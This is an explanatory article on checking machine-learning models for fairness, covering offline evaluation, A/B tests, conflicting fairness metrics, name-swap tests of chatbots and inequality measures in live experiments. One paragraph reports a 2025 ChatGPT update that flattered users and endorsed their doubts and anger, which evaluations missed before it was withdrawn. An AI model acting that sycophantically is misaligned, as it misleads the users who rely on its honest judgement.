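# Fairness Checks Before and After Launch: Development Tests and Live Experiments on Deployed Models

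## The two stages at which a model is checked

A fairness check compares a machine-learning model's results across groups of people, such as men and women or users in different countries. Companies that run large online services can make this comparison at two stages. While they are still building the model, they can do a development test, which engineers usually call offline evaluation. They run the model on stored data and examine its predictions, without showing users anything. Later, they can do a live experiment, better known as an A/B test, in which they randomly assign some users to the new model and others to the old one, then compare what the two sets of users do.

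Sepehri and DiCiccio (2020), in *Interpretable Assessment of Fairness During Model Evaluation*, describe pairing development tests with live experiments as the typical way to evaluate a new model. Both worked at LinkedIn, and they argue that engineers should check effectiveness and fairness for subgroups of users at both stages. They noted that very little research had been done on fairness in A/B tests at the time. They call the A/B test "post-launch" because real users are already using the model. More commonly, "launch" means the release of the new version to everyone, which happens after the live experiment.

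The development test measures a model's predictions, but it takes a live experiment to measure how the model affects people. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fairness through Experimentation* why a company would want both. An algorithm may seem to treat men and women alike and still drive women away from the product, which its error rates would not show.

### From training to full release

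A hypothetical job-alert service emails each of its 1,000,000 users a few openings every week, and a model picks which ones. The engineers have a new model that they think picks better.

The engineers trained the model on records of which alerts went to whom and who then applied. A model can score very well on its own training records simply by memorising their quirks, so engineers keep some records out of training, called the held-out data set, and test on those. *Deep neural network marketplace recommenders in online experiments* (2018) describes a simple version for an online marketplace. Records from before a chosen date are used for training and later ones for testing, and the score reflects how often the model's top few suggestions include something the user actually chose. Splitting by date makes sense because a live model always has to predict future behaviour from past records.

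The development test is mostly used to screen models before live testing. It costs little and puts no user at risk, whereas a live experiment takes weeks and may give customers a worse product in the meantime. According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), companies therefore use stored data to draw up a shortlist for live testing, even though the two tests' results often correlate weakly. LinkedIn's search teams may start with hundreds of candidates. *SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they replay a sample of past queries through each candidate and have a language model, calibrated against the judgements of product staff, grade the results. In one case, before any user had seen the new version, this exposed a 16% fall in a measure of how many good matches reach the top ten in searches for companies.

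Language model products have their own form of replay. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. Staff count how often the candidate misbehaves. Across several releases, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate after release. That is decent for rare events, though the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A more basic limit is that the stored conversations come from people talking to an older model, and people may use a more capable one differently.

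A live experiment gets round that limit by letting people react. The company assigns each user at random to the new model (the treatment) or the old one (the control). Random assignment does a great deal of work here. If the job-alert service offered the new model to volunteers, the volunteers would probably be its keenest job-seekers, and they would apply for more jobs whatever the model did. When a lottery decides, the two sets of users differ only by luck, and a difference in outcomes larger than luck can explain must come from the model. (This assumes that one user's assignment does not affect another user, which is not always true of a job market.)

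Nobody can observe the same person under both models in the same week, so the experiment measures an average effect, which is the mean outcome under treatment minus the mean outcome under control. Suppose half the users get the new model and 10.34% of them apply for a job within a week, compared with 9.8% of the control half. The average effect is 0.54 percentage points.

How much of that could be luck? The usual answer is a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For two shares p₁ and p₀, measured on n₁ and n₀ users, the range is

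(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ).

With 500,000 users in each group, the estimated gain is 0.54 ± 0.12 points, so the data are consistent with a true gain of about 0.42 to 0.66 points. Zero is well outside this range, so engineers would call the result statistically significant.

Checking one measure is seldom enough, because a change can raise it by damaging another. The job-alert service, for example, could probably get more applications by sending twice as many emails, but only until people unsubscribed. Companies therefore choose guardrails, which are measures that must not get worse by more than a set amount for a change to launch. In *AutoLR* (2026), which covers automated research on recommendation systems, each protected measure has its own allowed loss, and candidates must already meet these limits in the development test.

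Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes both stages for a model that suggests edits to programmers as they type. The team screened training snapshots on 19 hand-picked cases, tested those that passed on four larger benchmarks, tried the best ones in-house, and only then ran A/B tests on a small random fraction of users, mostly for a week or two. The guardrail metrics included how many suggestions people accepted, dismissed or ignored. A candidate had to achieve its intended gain with no statistically significant loss on any guardrail. Because an experiment can be too small to detect a real loss, the team also checked the width of the confidence intervals and held back a release when they were too wide to rule out an unacceptable loss.

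Companies rarely begin with half their users. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes the routine at LinkedIn, which was then running more than 5,000 experiments a year. A new version first goes to a small percentage of users, only to catch serious failures. Once the risk looks low, exposure should jump to the share that gives the most precise estimate. If a fraction q of the users get the treatment, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at one half. At 5% the variance is about five times larger, and the job-alert estimate would have a margin of ±0.27 points instead of ±0.12. *SQR* recommends staying at this stage for at least a week, since a one-day experiment over-represents heavy users. Some teams then pause briefly at a share such as 75% to check that the servers can handle the load. At every step, the team can go back, widen exposure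 or stay put, the three options listed in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019).

Platforms run too many experiments to deliberate much over any single change. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected the views of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. They report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts from three days to three months. Platforms use the resulting estimates, together with judgements about costs and benefits that no aggregate measure captures, to decide what to launch.

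After full launch, a company can still compare the new version with the old one only if it keeps a holdout, a small random share of users who stay on the old version. At LinkedIn this might be 5% of users for a month or more. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) notes that some platforms go further and keep a long-running group that never receives new features. Holdouts are a nuisance to maintain, and the users in them miss out if the new version is better.

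Everyone else can monitor the deployed model. Le and colleagues describe a week in which the rate of poor matches in LinkedIn's job search rose 40% while the closest measure based on user behaviour barely changed, so a team tracking only clicks and applications would have missed the problem.

Both stages can run as planned and still let a bad model through. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it, finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. None of the evaluations used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test had no measure that would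 have revealed it. Harm to one group can also go unnoticed if nobody splits the results by group, because the average hides it.

### Three questions about one launch

Three questions about a model need different evidence: whether it works, whether it works equally well for each group, and whether launching it leaves each group better or worse off. People often confuse these questions, partly because "fair" can refer to either of the last two.

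A model's efficacy is how well it does what it is for. In two successive A/B tests of LinkedIn's job alerts, Le and colleagues cut the rate of poor matches among the top ten results by 28.9% and then 50.9%, and the number of people using LinkedIn each day rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. Those are strong results for a product of that size, but they are averages over everyone in the experiment, so they don't show which users benefited.

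A development test can check whether a model's predictions work equally well for each group if the stored data record who belongs to which group. There are several formal definitions of "equally well", and they conflict. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the qualified people, a model that assesses everyone's qualifications accurately will produce that list. It treats the two groups equally, but women remain as scarce in the results as they are among qualified people. The LinkedIn team holds the model to equal treatment, concedes that this may preserve the status quo, and leaves the pursuit of more equal outcomes to the design of the product around the model.

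The natural way to tell whether a launch leaves a group better or worse off is to compare that group under the new version with the same group under the old. The average over all users can be badly misleading. Saint-Jacques and colleagues imagine a website with ten users who each visit once a day, and a new feature that doubles total visits. The feature may have doubled everyone's visits, or it may have more than quadrupled some people's while others came less often, and the average would be the same. They reviewed thousands of LinkedIn experiments and found that changes with no effect on average often did affect some users.

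A test of the model alone cannot answer that last question, because outcomes also depend on everything around the model. For example, the Copilot team left the model unchanged but stopped the editor from repeating suggestions that the programmer had ignored. Dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%, a change that no benchmark of the model's predictions would have detected.

### The job-alert example

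We now split the job-alert experiment by group. Of the 1,000,000 users, 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B, and half of each group is on the new model. In the development test, the new model satisfied predictive parity, meaning that among people with the same score, the same share went on to apply in both groups. The table gives the share of users who applied for a job within the week. We treat these rates as exact for now.

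| | Users | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900,000 | 10.0% | 10.6% | +0.6 points |
| Group B | 100,000 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 9.8% | 10.34% | +0.54 points |
| Group gap (A minus B) | | 2.0 points | 2.6 points | +0.6 points |

The overall gain is the average of the two groups' gains, weighted by size: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. Group B is so small that its lack of gain barely lowers the average. If the same rates held after a full launch, about 5,400 more people would apply for a job each week, all of them in group A.

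A product manager could argue for launching the new model by pointing out that it works, that it passed its fairness test, and that nobody in the table has lost anything, since group B applies at exactly the same rate as before. Holding it back would mean thousands fewer applications a week from group A and no benefit to group B. A critic could answer that the service was already doing less for group B, and that the company would now be choosing to widen the gap by nearly a third. Both calculations are correct, but the manager is comparing group B's application rate with its earlier rate, while the critic is comparing it with group A's.

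## What a development test of fairness measures

The new job-alert model passed its development test because the engineers measured fairness by predictive parity. The same model could have failed on the same data under a different measure. Three measures are in common use, and a team's choice among them determines what it counts as unfair.

### Three definitions

To calculate the measures, engineers need four facts about each person in the stored data: the person's group G, the model's score S, the decision D based on that score, and the outcome Y that the model is meant to predict. D is 1 if the service selects the person, for example to receive an alert, and 0 if it doesn't. Y is 1 if the person applies and 0 if not. P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of people in group A whom the service selects.

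Demographic parity requires the service to select the same share of every group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

This formula does not include the outcome Y, so a team that adopts it treats any difference in selection rates as unfair, even if one group is more interested in the job than the other.

Equalized odds compares people whose outcomes are the same:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

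When y = 1, this is the true positive rate, the share of would-be applicants who get an alert. When y = 0, it is the false positive rate, the share of uninterested people who get one. The model is unfair in this sense if it makes mistakes more often for one group. Some teams require equal rates only for the more harmful kind of mistake, and call this equality of opportunity.

Predictive parity compares people who have the same score:

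P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Under this definition, a model is unfair if its scores mean different things for different groups. If 80% of men with a score of 0.8 apply but 90% of women with that score do, the model underrates women. Many papers call this kind of fairness calibration and use "predictive parity" for a cruder version that pools everyone above the cutoff.

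### One model, three verdicts

Suppose a model scores 100 people in each group on how likely they are to apply for a particular opening if they hear about it. Every score is either 0.8 or 0.2, and the service alerts the high scorers. The scores are accurate in both groups. (Suppose also that the engineers know what everybody would have done, including people who got no alert. Real records seldom reveal that.)

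| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 would apply | 20, of whom 16 would apply |
| People with score 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 would apply | 80, of whom 16 would apply |
| Would apply, at score 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Would apply, at score 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 ≈ 6% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

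The model satisfies predictive parity exactly. It fails equalized odds because half of the people in group B who would have applied never hear about the job, compared with a fifth in group A. It also fails demographic parity because the service alerts 50 people in one group and 20 in the other.

The engineers could equalize the selection rates by alerting 35 people in each group. They would have to pick 35 of group A's 50 high scorers at random and add 15 low scorers to group B's 20 high scorers. The service would still send 70 alerts, but the expected number of applications would fall from 56 to 47.

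The service could also satisfy equalized odds by alerting about 34 of the high scorers in group A, and all the high scorers plus six or seven low scorers in group B. Both groups would then have a true positive rate of about 54% and a false positive rate of about 14%. However, a lottery would exclude about 16 people in group A who had the same score as people in group B who got the alert. The share of alerted people who would apply would also no longer be the same in both groups, at 80% in group A and about 65% in group B.

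### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the example arises because the two groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group who would apply. The base rate is 50% in group A and 32% in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that different base rates cause this conflict for any model that makes mistakes.

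"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" sets out three requirements. Scores must match actual outcome rates within each group, so that, for example, 80% of the people who score 0.8 have the outcome. The average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who don't. These last two requirements are a version of equalized odds for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

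The core of the proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who have the outcome, and y the average score of those who don't. If the scores are accurate, the group's average score must equal its base rate:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore y = (1 − x) · p/(1 − p)

If both groups share the same x and y but have different values of p, the second equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. In the example, x is 0.68 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Without perfect prediction, no adjustment that keeps the scores accurate could make both x and y equal across the groups. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three requirements only if the base rates are close to equal or its predictions are close to perfect.

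Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let v be the share of selected people who turn out to have the outcome. Then in any group:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

For group B this gives 0.47 × 0.25 × 50% ≈ 6%, as in the table. Two groups with the same v but different base rates cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, except in trivial cases such as a model that never selects anyone wrongly.

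Demographic parity also conflicts with equal true and false positive rates when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p times its true positive rate plus (1 − p) times its false positive rate, where p is the group's base rate. If groups with different base rates have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, their selection rates can match only when those two rates are equal. The model would then select would-be applicants no more often than anyone else. So a team whose groups have different base rates has to choose which fairness criteria to meet.

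### How Google, Meta and LinkedIn chose

Software tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Google's What-If Tool each calculate several fairness measures. The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit, released in 2020, does so for data sets too large for one machine and checks whether a difference between groups is bigger than chance would explain. But *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) points out that companies' toolkits have tended not to offer guidance on which measure is appropriate.

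In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (2019), Beutel, Chen and colleagues at Google compared false positive rates for a classifier that flags items that break an unnamed product's rules. Google acts against whatever the classifier flags, so a false positive penalises a user who has done nothing wrong. The team thought calibration was mathematically important but not very informative about what users experience. Few users had shared their demographic details, but there were enough for a test. Among items that broke no rule, the classifier flagged those from one group of users 5.3 times as often as everyone else's. For a second group, the ratio was 2.18.

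How much of this was the model's fault? Several human raters had judged each item, and their average rating showed how close it came to breaking the rules. Even among the innocent items, the affected users had more borderline cases, and a model can be forgiven for stumbling where people are unsure. Beutel and colleagues therefore compared items with the same average rating R and took a weighted average of the differences:

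gap = Σₐ wₐ × [ P(D = 1 | Y = 0, R = a, in the group) − P(D = 1 | Y = 0, R = a, not in the group) ]

The borderline cases explained only part of the gap. A team that adjusts for enough characteristics in this way may explain away a gap that matters. The Google researchers give the example of adjusting for what an item is used for. The classifier could then make more mistakes on a use that is especially popular with one group without affecting the measured gap.

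They then tried to fix the model. Replacing a simple linear model with a small neural network lowered the first group's ratio from 2.62 to 1.44. Adding a penalty to the training objective, proportional to the correlation between the model's score and group membership among innocent items, lowered it to 1.05. With a penalty for each group, the second group's ratio fell to 1.11, but its own false positive rate did not fall. The ratio must have fallen because the classifier flagged more innocent items from everyone else.

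At Meta, then called Facebook, Bakalar and colleagues preferred measures based on calibration. They separate questions about the product and its policies, such as whether a rule is fair to the people it covers, from questions about implementation, such as whether a model applies the rule evenly. To test implementation, they compare the share of each group's cases that actually break the rule at the cutoff, the score where the decision changes. If 60% of one group's posts at the cutoff break the rule but only 40% of another's do, the system is acting against the second group on weaker evidence. This comparison tests predictive parity at a single score.

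They object to equal selection rates and equal error rates mainly because enforcing them can hurt the people they are meant to protect. They note that in some lending situations, equalising false negative rates by race would predictably lower the credit scores of some African American borrowers. They also argue that a company should pursue fairness by changing how it uses a model's predictions, not by altering the predictions, which makes them less useful for every group. The Google team had altered its model's predictions by adding a fairness penalty to training, but it had little choice, because setting a separate cutoff for each group would have required knowing every user's group at the moment of decision.

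Fairness measures usually treat the recorded outcome as correct. That is a big assumption when the outcome is a human reviewer's verdict, so Meta's researchers also tested the reviewers. They used signal detection theory, from psychology, to infer whether reviewers applied a higher or lower threshold to content that affected particular groups.

LinkedIn chose predictive parity, starting from its stated mission of equal opportunities for equally qualified candidates. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022) explains that the company wanted a measure that would not count a difference in qualifications as bias in the algorithm. The paper gives the example of an employer who can see each candidate's chance of success and hires everyone with a chance of at least 0.6. In group O, two of the people hired have a chance of 0.6, one has 0.8 and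 one is certain to succeed, so the average is 0.75. In group X, four have a chance of 0.6, five have 0.8 and three are certain to succeed, so the average is 0.78. The employer applied the same standard to everyone, but the averages differ because strong candidates make up a larger share of those hired from group X. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, and it is the reason for comparing people with the same score instead of pooling everyone selected.

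Yu and Saint-Jacques applied their test to an early version of InstaJob, a real service much like the hypothetical job alert. InstaJob's score predicts an outcome, which is 1 if the candidate applies and gets attention from a recruiter, a fixed number between 0 and 1 if the candidate applies and gets none, and 0 if the candidate doesn't apply. They divided candidates into ten bands by score and compared men's and women's outcomes within each band. Men did systematically better than women with similar scores, so the model underrated men. Correcting this would have sent 17% more notifications to men and 22% fewer to women. The total outcome would have risen by less than 1%, because people near the cutoff seldom apply.

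Predictive parity can justify a fairness correction that takes away a fifth of women's job notifications, though many people will find that perverse. The justification is that the old scores had let less promising candidates in ahead of more promising ones. But "promising" partly means "likely to get a recruiter's attention". If some recruiters favour men, an accurate model will learn and reproduce that preference while satisfying predictive parity perfectly. Yu and Saint-Jacques accept that recruiters may be biased, but they count this as human bias, which they would address by changing the product. That position is coherent, but it means that passing the test is little evidence that the service as a whole treats women fairly.

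LinkedIn retired the audited version of InstaJob but kept the general approach. Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, one of the Meta authors, later led LinkedIn's 2023 paper on holding models to equal treatment. Alex Beutel, who led the Google study, went on to OpenAI, where all three measures were awkward to apply to the product.

### Rankings

Ranked lists don't give anyone a plain yes or no, and a small change in score can move a candidate up or down one place. LinkedIn therefore tests for equal outcomes at every score, not just at a cutoff. In an early version of People You May Know, which suggests new contacts, Yu and Saint-Jacques found that the model underrated women. Correcting the scores would have moved women up by 0.43 places on average and men down by 0.37.

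Researchers have proposed many other fairness measures for rankings, and some work poorly. Rampisela's doctoral thesis, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025, published online in 2026), examines more than 29 of these measures. Some assess fairness to the items in the lists, or to the people and businesses behind them, who benefit from exposure. Others assess fairness to users, who benefit from good recommendations.

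Fairness scores can be hard to interpret. Rampisela cites two measures that both run from 0, the fairest, to 1. On the same set of systems, one gave results between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1, so a team could call the same systems nearly perfect or seriously unfair, depending on the measure. Other measures are undefined on particular data because they require dividing by zero. Some can never reach the fair end of their scale, because a service with fewer recommendation slots than items cannot give every item equal exposure. Rampisela repairs several measures by rescaling them so that the fairest achievable list gets the fairest score. Even then, most of them are safer for comparing models on the same data than for deciding whether a given score, such as 0.05, is fair.

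Averages over groups can also hide a lot. One measure in the thesis is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. For n values with mean m, it is

Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²m)

and equals 0 when all the values are the same. In one example, recommendation quality averaged 0.546 for a group of 11 users and 0.471 for a group of 901. Treating the two averages as two values gives a Gini index of only 0.037. Across the 912 individuals, it is 0.446. The groups look alike because each contains some users with excellent recommendations and others with terrible ones. The groups were hand-picked to illustrate the point, but Rampisela found the same masking in experiments with eight recommendation models and three data sets, and the fairest model for groups was not always the fairest for individuals. A team that reports only the difference between men and women may therefore miss most of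 the inequality among its users.

### Swapping names in requests to chatbots

Chatbots are even harder to test for fairness. When someone asks for a fairy tale, there is no selection decision and no correct outcome to compare the response with. Researchers can send the same request under different names and see whether the answer changes. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan used a similar method to test employers in a 2004 study. They sent out thousands of fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

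Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, did this with ChatGPT. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone whose application or loan the model is assessing. The user's name can matter because ChatGPT may remember it from an earlier conversation. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

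The team sorted 1.1 million real requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. For each request, they generated answers under names that Americans associate with women or men and with four racial or ethnic groups. A second language model, GPT-4o, then compared pairs of answers without being shown which name had produced which answer. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to the woman.

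A chatbot can give two different answers to the same request by chance, so a single pair proves nothing. One of the real requests asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks either meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs will have education for the woman and engineering for the man, and another quarter will have the reverse. OpenAI therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

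net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

Here the result is zero, as it should be. If women got the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%, the net rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 20%.

On a random sample of requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. Every other model stayed below 1% on every task. The team found no statistically significant difference in answer quality by gender or race. Stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from instructions the user had written, so testing only one of these sources could give a misleading rate.

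These results depend on the accuracy of the grader, GPT-4o. Its ratings of gender stereotypes had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. The correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names, so the low rates for gender are much more trustworthy than those for ethnicity. The requests were all in English. Swapping names also cannot reveal bias related to how people write or what they ask about, since those stay the same in both versions. Eloundou and colleagues mention other research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people with weaker English.

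OpenAI still uses a form of the test. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, it tested the model on more than 600 difficult prompts. In each conversation, the user first gives a name typical of men or women, then makes a request. GPT-4o still grades the responses, and the comparison covers only gender, where GPT-4o agreed best with people. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o mini. It estimates that they are about ten times harder than normal use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate in typical conversations. That factor is weak because prompts that were unusually hard for GPT-4o mini may not be as hard for GPT-5.6, or hard at all.

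The choice of prompts can decide the result. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women. They varied the occupation, the wording and the settings that control randomness, for 3,200 combinations. They counted how often stereotyped words appeared and treated 5% as the level at which a typical auditor would flag a problem. The rate was above 5% for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a memo for a personnel department. An auditor who tried only one kind of prompt could therefore have failed or cleared the model for every group, depending on the prompt.

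These rates show how common stereotypes are in the answers, not how unequally the model treats the groups. Still, the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's finding that stereotypes are most common in stories, and it is a good reason to distrust any single headline figure. Vladimirova and colleagues want developers to publish their prompts, settings and grading methods with every fairness result, and to count refusals, which many auditors discard as missing data. A chatbot that refuses one group's requests more often is treating that group worse, even if there is nothing wrong with the answers it gives.

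### What a development test can establish

Most of these difficulties concern what to measure and how to read the result. Once a team has settled those questions, it can rerun the test on every new version of the model for little more than the cost of computing time. The Google team trained each version of its classifier ten times and averaged the results to avoid mistaking a lucky training run for an improvement. Running ten live experiments for each version would be too expensive.

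Eloundou and colleagues ran their test on four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which developers reward the answers they prefer. The finished models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less gender stereotyping on the tasks in this comparison. OpenAI did not have to give the unfinished models to users to learn that this stage had reduced the stereotyping.

The test's greatest strength is that it isolates the model. In a name-swap test, only the name changes, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from how the model responds to names. Engineers can then focus on that response. Bakalar and colleagues describe how researchers at Jigsaw, a Google company, noticed that their classifier for toxic comments was flagging innocuous ones that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They added more neutral sentences with those words to the training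 data, and the classifier improved. IBM responded in a similar way when outside researchers found that its system for recognising gender in photographs did poorly on dark-skinned women. It trained a new system on more representative data and reported that the error rate for these women had fallen almost tenfold.

Sometimes a model is unfair because of what it predicts. Bakalar and colleagues also describe a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their need for care. African American patients tended to cost less than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its scores could have been equally accurate about costs for both groups and passed a test of predictive parity. Researchers needed stored data on patients' health as well as their costs to find the problem.

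## What a live experiment measures

In a live experiment, the job-alert company can count real applications, both in total and for each group, whereas a development test could only check predictions of them.

### Group effects and the effect gap

A group effect is the average change that a new version causes within one group. Random assignment works within each group as well as overall, so each group is a smaller experiment inside the large one, and its effect is a plain difference between two averages:

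effect in group g = average outcome in g under the new model − average outcome in g under the old model

For the job alert, this gives 10.6% − 10.0% = 0.6 points in group A and 8.0% − 8.0% = 0 in group B. (Group B's estimate would be less precise in practice, because the group has a ninth as many users.) The effect gap is the difference between these effects, here 0.6 points. It always equals the change in the group gap, because both calculations use the same four averages. In this example, the group gap grew from 2.0 to 2.6 points.

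An experiment compares the new version with the old one, which may itself have been unfair. Suppose the new model had raised applications by 0.6 points in both groups. The effect gap would be zero, and the team might report no difference between the groups. Yet group B would still apply 2 points less often than group A. If that was because the old model sent group B worse openings, the new model would be doing the same, and the effect gap would not show it.

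The team could see the 2-point gap among the control users, but could not learn its cause from the experiment. Group B's members may be happier in their jobs, or they may have stopped opening alerts after years of poor ones. The company randomised which model users got, not the two groups' histories, so it would need other evidence to explain the old gap, such as a development test of the old model.

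Once a company knows who belongs to which group, it can calculate an effect gap in minutes, but published live tests seldom include one or any other fairness measure. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, reviewed methods for reducing bias in systems that retrain on users' reactions to their own recommendations. From 347 papers, they kept 24 that had tested a method in a simulation or on live users. Ten of the 24 used live tests, and seven of those reported only performance, such as how often people clicked. Two of the remaining three also ran simulations, so their fairness results may not have come from live users. Ordinary product experiments presumably report fairness even less often, since these papers were about reducing bias. Companies may calculate more than they publish.

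### Losses that an average can hide

The product manager who wanted to launch the new job-alert model said that nobody in the table had lost anything. No group had, but some people within the groups may have. In group B, 8% applied under each model. Those could be the same people, or the new model could have led an entirely different 8% to apply.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that, except in trivial cases, no amount of data can tell these possibilities apart, because nobody experiences both versions at once. An experiment can only put limits on the harm. If p₀ is the share who apply under the old model and p₁ the share who apply under the new one, then the share of people who would have applied under the old model but not under the new one lies between

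max(p₀ − p₁, 0) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Between 0% and 8% of group B, or up to 8,000 people, could have lost out. Up to 10% of group A could have lost out too, even though the group's average rose.

Extra information about users can narrow the range. Suppose that half of group B lives in cities, where the application rate rose from 6% to 8%, and half lives in the countryside, where it fell from 10% to 8%. Group B's average is still 8% under both models, but at least 2% of the rural users must have lost out. That is 1% of group B, so the range becomes 1% to 8%. Kallus's method repeats this calculation for every kind of user that the data can distinguish and then averages the results.

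Such a range is usually too wide to decide whether to launch, but it does rule out the common inference that a change with no average effect has harmed nobody.

### Measuring inequality without naming groups

A team must choose the groups and know who is in them before it can calculate a group effect. Kahn (2020), in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site*, quotes LinkedIn researcher Guillaume Saint-Jacques as saying that the company had no data for many protected categories, such as ethnicity and religion. A change can also hurt people whom nobody had thought of as a group, such as those with few professional contacts.

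Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore borrowed the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare how unequal incomes are in different countries. They apply it to whatever the experiment counts, such as visits or job applications per user. For n users with values xᵢ and mean m, the index is

A = 1 − [ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ^(1−ε) ]^(1/(1−ε)) / m

The parameter ε (epsilon) stands for aversion to inequality. When ε is 0, the index is 0 for any set of values, as suits someone who cares only about the total. At 0.5, the formula amounts to averaging the users' square roots, squaring the result and comparing it with the ordinary mean. (At exactly 1, the geometric mean takes the place of the bracket.)

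Suppose one user visits once a week and another visits three times. The square roots of their visit counts are 1 and 1.73, which average 1.37, and the square of that is 1.87. The ordinary mean is 2, so the index is 1 − 1.87/2 ≈ 0.067. If both users visited twice, the index would be 0. Someone with this degree of aversion to inequality would consider one visit and three visits only as good as 1.87 visits each, and would give up 6.7% of all visits to make them equal. With ε at 0.9, the index for the same pair would be about 0.12.

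LinkedIn chooses ε by asking people how many visits they would give up to make usage more equal. Respondents imagine running a company that expects a million visits a week next year, 95% of them from the busier half of its users. Engineers could bring that share down to 70%, but total visits would fall, so respondents give the lowest total they would accept. Under the formula, an answer of about 750,000 corresponds to an ε of 0.5, and a higher answer, such as 900,000, corresponds to a lower ε. The index therefore includes a value judgement, and two managers with different values of ε could disagree about the size of the same change in inequality.

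Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest treating a rise of 0.01 in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of visits, as judged by the person who chose ε. This approximation is good when inequality is low, but if the index is already 0.5, the same rise is equivalent to losing 2%.

In an experiment, the team calculates the index once for the treatment users and once for the control users. To judge whether luck could explain the difference, it divides by the standard error:

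z = (A_T − A_C) / √( σ_T²/n_T + σ_C²/n_C )

Here σ² measures how much the index varies between samples, and a z beyond about ±1.96 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper prints the formula without the square root, which is needed for the comparison with a normal distribution. The researchers checked their formula for σ² by repeatedly resampling real LinkedIn data, and the two estimates typically agreed to within 4%.

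### When an experiment reaches only some users

Many experiments include only part of a site's users, and a feature can affect inequality among those users differently from inequality across the whole site. Suppose 80% of a site's users visit once a week, 10% visit nine times and 10% visit sixteen times. The company tests a feature on the two busier groups, and those who visited nine times now visit sixteen times. Among the people in the experiment, the Atkinson index at 0.5 falls from 0.02 to 0. Across the whole site it rises from 0.32 to 0.36, because the gap between the once-a-week users and the rest has grown.

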